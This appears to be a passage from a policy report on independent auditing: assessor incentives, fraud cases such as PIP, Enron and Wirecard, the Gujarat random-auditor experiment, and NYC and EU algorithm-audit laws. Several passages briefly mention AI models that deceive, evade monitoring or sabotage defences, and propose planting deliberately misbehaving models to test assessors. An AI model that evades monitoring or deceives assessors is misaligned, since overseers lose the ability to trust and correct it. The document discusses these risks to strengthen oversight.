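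It is unclear how many firms have completed this process. *EU AI Act*, Article 35, requires the Commission to publish and update a list. The process appears to have started slowly. Member states had to appoint the responsible authorities by 2 August 2025, but most were behind schedule a week earlier, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. BSI was still awaiting a decision on its designation in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were also late in appointing the authorities that designate assessors of medical devices containing AI. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties gives them more time.

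Accreditation bodies also have to learn about AI. In May 2026 EA and the Commission held a workshop on new EU rules for machinery, partly to help accreditation bodies judge whether an assessor understands safety functions that run on AI.

### The PIP breast implants

A notified body can miss a manufacturer's use of undeclared material. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants.

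A 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, describes how TÜV Rheinland inspected the breast implant maker PIP. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They did not have the implants tested or look at the company's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud, which the French medical regulator uncovered in 2010.

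The court held that notified bodies at the time had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to act if there was evidence that a device might break the rules. National courts had to decide on compensation, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

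Official designation did not make up for inspections that a dishonest company could prepare for. This one case does not show how often notified bodies miss fraud or whether most of them do poor work. The EU drew a similar lesson, and its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, and to test samples.

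Certifiers of AI management systems still work mostly by appointment. Under the rules in NABCB's form, they agree the dates with the company beforehand and tell it who is coming. They can arrive unannounced to investigate a complaint or a change, but nothing requires routine unannounced visits. A developer that wanted to hide an unsafe internal model would have time to prepare. To find the model, auditors would need evidence like the invoices in the PIP case, such as records of computing use.

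### Britain's three options

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its government has been looking for ways to raise quality in a largely voluntary market. Its 2025 roadmap estimates that the assurance industry employs 12,500 people and could grow from about £1 billion to more than £18.8 billion a year by 2035. That forecast depends on removing barriers to AI adoption, and it comes from a department that wants the industry to grow.

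The UK government names four obstacles:

- *Quality.* Customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them when the roadmap came out. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- *Skills.* Assurance firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance, and nobody has settled what combination of these an assessor needs.
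- *Access to information.* Companies worry about revealing secrets, and some don't keep their records in a form that an assessor could use.
- *Innovation.* New kinds of AI need new tests, but there are few places where developers and assessors can work on them together, and investors have little reason to pay for them.

The government then compared three ways of improving quality. It could certify the people who do the work, certify the processes they use, or accredit the firms that employ them.

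Certifying people would let an assurance firm prove that its staff are qualified, and it would give newcomers a recognised way into the field. Britain has done something similar in cybersecurity, where a professional council has defined what practitioners should know. But a qualification needs courses and exams, and few exist for AI assurance. It is also hard to separate the profession from data science, privacy and cybersecurity. The government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body.

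Certifying a process would mean, for example, giving a quality mark to one method of auditing for bias. Customers would know what they were buying, and international standards would make the service easier to sell abroad. The government's main objection was that best practice is still emerging, so a certificate could imply agreement that does not exist and make a firm reluctant to improve its method. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that the cost put off many firms. Assurance providers also combine several processes to suit each client, so a certificate for one of them might not reveal much about the whole service.

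Accreditation would give customers a register of AI assurance firms to search and might help British firms win business abroad. But an accreditation body needs a standard to judge firms against, and few exist for AI assurance. The services also vary so much that one set of requirements would be hard to write.

The government chose to start with people and considered the market too immature for the other two. Less than three months later, UKAS accredited BSI to certify AI management systems, so accreditation was already workable for that one service. Firms that test frontier models for deception or examine a developer's safety argument had no comparable route.

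Certifying people also does not solve some of the most serious problems. A well-qualified auditor still learns little if the developer refuses access, and may still face pressure from an employer that wants to keep the client. Accreditation addresses that pressure more directly because it covers the firm's independence as well as its employees' skills.

To carry out the plan, the government said it would convene a consortium of professional bodies and organisations involved in standards and accreditation. In its first year, the consortium was supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework, and work out what information each type of assessor needs from clients. A scheme to certify or register professionals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. It is unclear how much of this the consortium has completed. Separately, the government promised £11 million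 for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

### Turning assurance into a profession

People who work in AI assurance support professional credentials but disagree about how the credentials should work. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for *Going pro?*, a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each assessors need and who should award the credentials. Some warned that certification might not make assessors' methods consistent enough to improve the results.

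The interviewees also had mixed feelings about standards. A standard sets out what an assessor should cover, but some had found that it also limited what they looked for and could conclude. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, though it is consistent with the problem of box-ticking.

The government's worry about certifying processes too soon also applies to certifying people. An examiner has to decide which answers are right. This is reasonable for questions about sampling or conflicts of interest, where other professions have long experience, but much harder for questions about whether a model would try to undermine human control, because researchers have no settled way to measure this. If examiners treated one current method as correct, assessors might keep using it after better ones appeared, and clients might see no reason to pay for anything else.

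Groves and colleagues recommend dividing certification into separate tracks, so that people can qualify in the specialisms they need. Separate tracks would also make it easier to keep credentials up to date. For example, an examining body could offer a stable qualification in audit methods now and add one in testing frontier models, with a shorter expiry period, when the science is firmer.

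## Who chooses and pays the assessor

A qualified assessor can still have a reason to be lenient, because the company under assessment usually chooses the assessor, agrees the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The assessor knows before starting work that a company that dislikes a harsh report can hire another firm next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

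AI assessors get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Refusing fees, as METR does for its risk assessments, removes only part of the conflict of interest, because the assessor still needs developers' permission to access their models.

### When leniency pays

An assessor who has found a serious fault can report it and risk losing the client, or leave it out and risk a penalty. Leniency pays when

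*q* × *V* > *d* × *P*

Here *V* is the value of future fees from the client, and *q* is how much an adverse finding raises the chance of losing those fees. *d* is the chance that somebody discovers a false report, and *P* is what the discovery would cost the assessor in fines, damages and lost business.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays its assessor $1 million a year and would otherwise stay for five more years. Reporting an adverse finding raises the chance of losing the developer by 40 percentage points, which costs the assessor an expected $2 million. A false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, with a $10 million penalty if it is, for an expected cost of $500,000. The assessor can therefore expect to be $1.5 million better off by being lenient.

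| Change to the invented case | Expected fees lost through honesty | Expected penalty for leniency | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| The assessor also sells the developer $1 million of consulting a year | $4 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| The penalty doubles | $2 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Repeat checks raise the chance of discovery to 25% | $2 million | $2.5 million | No |
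| Only one year of the contract remains and nobody can renew it | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | No |
| An outside body picks the assessor, and the developer cannot dismiss it | Nothing | $0.5 million | No |

With the other numbers unchanged, honesty becomes more profitable than dishonesty once the chance of discovery passes 20%. A penalty above $40 million would have the same effect, but a small assessor would go bankrupt long before paying that much.

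The model leaves out the cost of the assessment. If a thorough assessment costs $400,000 more than a superficial one, an assessor whom the developer cannot dismiss still gains by skimping whenever the expected penalty is below $400,000. Removing the client's power to choose the assessor therefore works best when somebody also checks the assessor's work. The model also assumes that leniency is calculated, although much of it may be unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

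### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. Andersen advised on some of the deals that hid Enron's losses and then audited the accounts that included those deals. In February 2001, Andersen staff discussed the Enron finance chief's conflicts of interest. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and judged that they could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015). Enron went bankrupt that December.

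The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after disclosing that half its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. EY had audited the company for nearly ten years, PYMNTS reports, and had given it unqualified opinions. Agence Europe's *Luis Garicano and Sven Giegold call for comprehensive reform* reports that the two members of the European Parliament blamed a system that gives auditors a strong incentive to satisfy the companies that select and pay them. They may be right, but the case does not prove it, because Germany's audit regulator, Apas, never formally decided whether EY had acted with intent or negligence, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

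Some of the people who assessed the Boeing 737 MAX for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were Boeing employees. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' staff, partly because it has too few experts of its own. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about safety problems but had not passed them on. Governments that are short of AI experts may be tempted to delegate in the same way.

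### The Gujarat experiment

These cases don't establish how often such failures happen or whether a different arrangement would have prevented them. The best evidence on both questions comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

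Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half at random to a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
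- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

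The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The effect on air pollution alone was small and statistically insignificant, and the estimated overall reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the most serious penalties,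 since the regulator used its harshest measures, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though they had not randomised its timing. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the effect might fade over time, for instance if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

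Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor without input from auditors or the regulator's officials, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to government guidelines, and some clauses still refer to audits assigned by the company. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

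### What carries over to AI

AI assessors face the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors. A developer can shop for a lenient assessor, and a fee too low to pay for proper testing encourages shortcuts. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that licensing, term limits and the threat of losing a certificate are enough by themselves, because Gujarat had all three before the reform.

Back-checks are much harder to transfer to AI. A college could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be repeated almost as directly. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the chatbot that an assessor tested, a second laboratory can send it another 1,000 dangerous requests and compare the refusal rates. But that laboratory needs comparable access, and perhaps a lot of computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But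 How Much?* (2026) points out that the debate about access has neglected how much data and computing power a meaningful audit requires.

Other conclusions depend on judgement, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a model that was trying to evade it. Two careful teams might disagree, with no measurement to settle the matter. Paying assessors a bonus for agreeing with a second team could then do harm, because an assessor who found a fault that the second team missed would lose the bonus.

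Overseers could instead plant faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They did not need to, because pollution varies on its own. In AI, an overseer could train a model to misbehave in particular circumstances, give it to several assessors and count how many found the problem. This would measure skill as well as honesty, but only for the kinds of fault the overseer had thought of.

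Gujarat's regulator also used its powers, disconnecting the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. More accurate reports about an AI developer may change little if nobody acts on them.

### Pooled fees and assigned assessors

A levy could pay for assessments without letting developers choose who carries them out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so ten audits a year would cost at least $10 million. If developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion (an invented figure), a levy of 0.01% would raise that amount. Running the levy would be harder than raising the money. A government would probably have to make it compulsory, and someone would have to set the assessors' fees. Assessors might cut corners if the fees were too low, as they did in Gujarat, and developers would be paying for waste if the fees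 were too high. Whoever controlled the pool could also weaken the assessors by cutting its budget.

When a public body assigns assessors, the companies they assess cannot threaten to dismiss them, and random assignment also stops officials from choosing a friendly or hostile assessor. But random assignment only makes sense if the candidates are more or less interchangeable. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. AI assessors are scarcer and more specialised. SecureBio's experts on biological weapons cannot simply replace Apollo Research's experts on deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo about 15 to 20.

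A public body could instead choose assessors for their skills, but this would give its officials discretion. It would then have to publish its reasons and let developers object to an assessor who worked for a competitor. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) lists a related suggestion from public comments for an oversight board that would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest.

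### Rotation, consulting bans and cooling-off periods

Other remedies let the developer choose its assessor but limit the relationship. Under *rotation*, an assessor must give up a client after a fixed period. In the invented case, rotation makes leniency unprofitable only when less than 15 months of fees remain, and an assessor who has just begun a five-year term still has nearly five years of fees to lose. Rotation also brings in a successor who may notice old mistakes, but every new assessor has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues think assignments of more than a year may be better where that learning is expensive, as it would be at a frontier developer.

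After Wirecard, Germany stopped letting companies extend an audit firm's engagement beyond ten years and cut the limit for the partner in charge from seven years to five, according to Bloomberg Tax's *How the Wirecard Case Has Impacted the German Audit Market*. EY had audited Wirecard for just under ten years, so the ten-year limit might not have removed it in time. The United States considered compulsory rotation after Enron, with support from three former chairmen of its securities regulator, but Congress did not adopt it.

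Consulting bans stop assessors from examining their own advice and reduce how much they earn from each client. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls it a serious conflict of interest to act as both auditor and consultant to a company. Germany's reform also banned auditors of listed companies, banks and similar firms from giving those clients tax advice. An opinion column in the NZ Herald argues that separating the two businesses does not change the basic incentives that lead auditors to cut corners. In the model, removing the $1 million of consulting reduces the expected loss from honesty from $4 million to $2 million, but that is still four times the expected penalty. A strict ban also has a drawback in a young field, because the people who know how to test a safeguard are often best able to advise on fixing it.

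*Cooling-off periods* make people wait before they move between a developer and an assessor. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, because otherwise an assessor might go easy on a future employer, or a former employee might judge decisions they helped make. But much of the relevant expertise comes from working at a developer, and knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, so a two-year wait would make a former employee less useful as an assessor as well as more independent.

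Together, these rules could leave a developer with little choice of assessor. Suppose six firms can assess a particular risk. Two have advised the developer, one has reached its term limit, and another has just hired the developer's head of testing. That leaves two, and if both are busy, the audit has to wait or somebody has to grant an exemption. Rules that are reasonable for accountants may therefore need to come in gradually as the number of AI assessors grows. Until then, assessors can at least disclose their fees, their other work for the developer and their staff's previous jobs.

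### Insurers as payers

An insurer that covers harm from AI can lose money if an assessor overlooks a danger, so Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors. An insurer could hire an assessor to examine the developer before setting a premium, and charge less if the safeguards were good. The developer would still pay for the assessment through its premium, but the assessor would depend on the insurer, which wants accurate information. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this approach.

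An insurer would pay for audits only if it covered the risk. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm, and a wealthy developer may go without insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This would create demand for audits without a general law making them compulsory.

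An insurer also doesn't pay for losses above its policy limit. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. It therefore has good reason to investigate frequent, moderate harms but less reason to pay for expensive research into a catastrophe. It may also keep the audit report to itself, or accept a weak audit to win a customer from a competitor.

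Large customers such as banks and hospitals could also pay, but each would prefer that the others paid. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

### The case for letting companies pay

Letting developers choose and pay their assessors has advantages. It needs no new law or public fund, and the companies that create the risk bear the cost. A developer may also know better than an official which assessor has the right skills, and may speak more openly to one it has chosen. If assessors were guaranteed work instead, they could become lazy. Defenders of the arrangement rely on reputation and liability to keep assessors honest, since an assessor with 20 clients should not want to please one at the risk of losing the other 19.

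Some evidence supports this. Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. NTIA judged the US system of financial auditing, in which companies pay their auditors, to be relatively effective. But a public regulator also inspects audit firms in that system, so its record is only weak evidence that reputation works alone.

A damaged reputation can ruin an auditor. Andersen gave up its US licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over Enron, and the Supreme Court overturned the verdict too late to save it, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* puts the job losses at 28,000. That risk had not stopped Andersen from keeping Enron as a client. The staff who handle a large account gain from keeping it, while the whole firm shares the loss if something goes wrong.

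EY's punishment was milder. Apas fined it €500,000 and banned it from taking new audit clients "of public interest" for two years, but let it renew existing contracts, as Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports. Commercial decisions by Commerzbank, KfW and DWS also hurt the firm.

Holding auditors liable has been slow. In October 2026, more than six years after Wirecard collapsed, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a ruling that had reduced investors' hopes of damages from EY, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). The court held that a model case, meant to settle questions common to many lawsuits, was inadmissible against the auditor. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that investors' lawyers welcomed the decision and wanted to resume the suspended individual suits. Germany's reform after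 Wirecard also raised the limits on auditors' liability, which increases the penalty in the model but not the likelihood of discovery.

As checks on assessors, reputation and liability both depend on mistakes coming to light. Missing cash is eventually hard to hide, but if no model attempts sabotage, an assessor who wrongly approved a developer's defences against it looks as good as a careful one. Both checks are therefore likely to work better for frequent, visible failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous answers, than for rare catastrophes.

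AI developers could pay a fixed fee for assessments while an outside body chose the assessor from the few that are qualified and had a second team repeat some of the tests. Similarly, plants in Gujarat pay for their audits but cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

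## What earlier compulsory audits of algorithms achieved

Two laws already make companies hire and pay outside auditors to examine their algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms. Neither law targets frontier AI models, but researchers can study the audits published under both.

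### How Local Law 144 measures bias

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

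The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what auditors have to calculate. They may not have helped to make, sell or use the tool, and they may not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. Their main task is to work out an *impact ratio* for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. This is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the most-selected group. Three of the groups in the department's own example show how it works:

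| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

White men have the highest selection rate, 52.2%, so the auditor divides every other group's rate by that figure. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio for that group would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but the audit may then show very little about how the tool treats the smallest groups.

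US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break others.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but the employer may use a different cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

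### Who decided whether a tool was covered

In practice, employers decided whether the rules applied to them. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, if the other had told its recruiters to give the score no more weight than their own notes. An applicant would have no way of knowing whether the rules covered an employer's use of the software.

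*Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute and four co-authors, examined how the city arrived at these rules. *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, summarises the earlier paper as concluding that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and contributed to the law's narrow focus on race and sex, which leaves out age, disability and pregnancy.

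### The search for published audits

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a determined job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Wright and colleagues had drawn the 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for employers who mainly hire for other kinds of work.

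Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether anything had been missed. They ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the law's scope, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Researchers could count the employers that had complied, but they could not tell how many were required to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

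One employer replied that it used hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law may do the most good by making employers consider whether they need such software. Not using it would reduce bias from algorithms, but discrimination might not fall, because human recruiters can be biased too and nobody has to audit them.

### What the published audits contained

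Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study's audits were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 could help somebody sue these employers for discrimination, while not publishing risked only a fine from the city, which made little effort to find violations.

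Gerchick of the American Civil Liberties Union and colleagues later collected every audit they could find, which by early November 2024 came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the Cornell figure, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. It also shows that many employers published unflattering results, so selective publication can be only part of the reason there are so few audits.

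Many of the audits were poor evidence about the tools. Employers are supposed to provide data from real applicants, but the rules allow auditors to use "test data" when real data is too scarce. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores favour no group, so in a large sample the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In other audits, the reported selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. More than half had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group.

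Missing information was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9 for women, but nobody recorded the sex of 40 other applicants. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 140, and the ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8, though they accept that this is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would have been 28%.

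Some auditors nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic information on the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

Auditors also told Groves and co-authors that they struggled to get the data they needed. Most employers lease their hiring software, so the vendor holds the model and its training data, but Local Law 144 imposes duties only on employers and employment agencies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

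### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, but few complaints could have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place.

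The department had also looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches when they examined the same audits. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own procedure for reviewing audits or consulted the city's technology office.

How much more the department could have done is debatable. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to start investigations on its own, but it did not need that power to read audits on public websites properly or to make sure that complaints reached it. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

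Enforcement of Local Law 144 may now become stricter. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over the department around the start of 2026, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. It is unclear whether the department has penalised anyone under the law yet. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

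### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's audits cover much more. Any platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must be audited every year, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which range from specific ones, such as offering users a feed that does not depend on profiling them, to broad ones, such as identifying and reducing the "systemic risks" that the service creates for society.

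*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that auditors have to reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes the EU's draft rules for these audits, which tell auditors to consider three risks also familiar from accounting. *Inherent risk* is the risk that a company will break a rule because of the nature of its business. *Control risk* is the risk that the company's own checks will not prevent or catch the breach, and *detection risk* is the risk that the auditor will miss it too.

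Accountants often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get the chance of an undetected breach. If these are 40%, 50% and 25%, the chance is 5%. If the auditor then learns that the company's checks do not work at all, the control risk rises to 100%, and the auditor has to do enough extra testing to halve the detection risk and keep the overall figure at 5%. But nobody has good data for estimating any of these risks for a platform.

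The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the Act's requirement that any opinion short of "positive" come with specific recommendations and a timetable. The company must then take steps to carry out the recommendations, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025). New York's law does not require employers to act on a bad result after publishing it.

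### What the audit rounds found

Large accounting firms did much of the auditing. In the first round, whose reports came out in late 2024, EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how these auditors checked the platforms' algorithms and found their methods inconsistent and lacking in technical depth. It recommends that auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. For example, an auditor could turn profiling off on a test account, watch 50 football videos and see whether the feed fills up with football. This would test whether the feature actually works as described in the company's documents.

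*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers how auditors could assess systemic risks by sampling a platform's content and having people judge whether it is legal. Auditors would need large samples to find rare kinds of illegal posts, just as evaluators need many trials to find an AI model's rare failures.

The second round of audits covered 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Compact reports that the audits revealed problems with transparency and user protection. KPMG sells these audits, so its analysis is not a neutral assessment of their quality. A third round was due towards the end of 2026.

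The audit reports have been useful to outsiders. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* uses them to compare how social media platforms let influencers label paid posts. This comparison is possible because every platform has the same duty and must publish its auditor's report, with confidential parts removed.

Critics complain that auditors have had to invent their own criteria, which is plausible given the wording of the Act, at least for the broad duties. For example, the Act sets no limit on how many harmful videos a teenager may see before a platform has failed to reduce a systemic risk. Without an agreed measure, the auditor has to choose one or accept the company's. Two auditors could then give different opinions on the same platform, and readers could not tell whether a "positive" opinion meant that the platform was safe or that the criteria were easy to meet. The complaint applies less to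 specific duties, such as offering a feed without profiling, because an auditor can establish whether the feed exists. The remaining problem with those duties is how thoroughly auditors test.

The European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (datalawgy, *DSA tracker #10*). It imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025. The audits cannot have prompted that case, because the Commission opened it in December 2023, before any audit report was public. It is unclear whether the Commission has used audit reports as evidence in this or any later case.

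### The two laws compared

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Race and sex bias in certain hiring and promotion tools; the employer judges whether its tool is covered | A wide range of duties; the Commission names the platforms covered |
| Criteria | An exact formula with no pass mark | A verdict on each platform, but few agreed measures for the broad duties |
| Access | No duty on vendors, who hold most of the data | Platforms must give auditors relevant data, entry to premises and answers to questions |
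| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website | A full report, with confidential parts removed |
| Enforcement | A city agency; up to $1,500 per violation per day | The Commission; up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The difference in scope probably matters most. It is publicly known which platforms the DSA covers, so a missing audit would be obvious, but no one knows how many audits there should be in New York.

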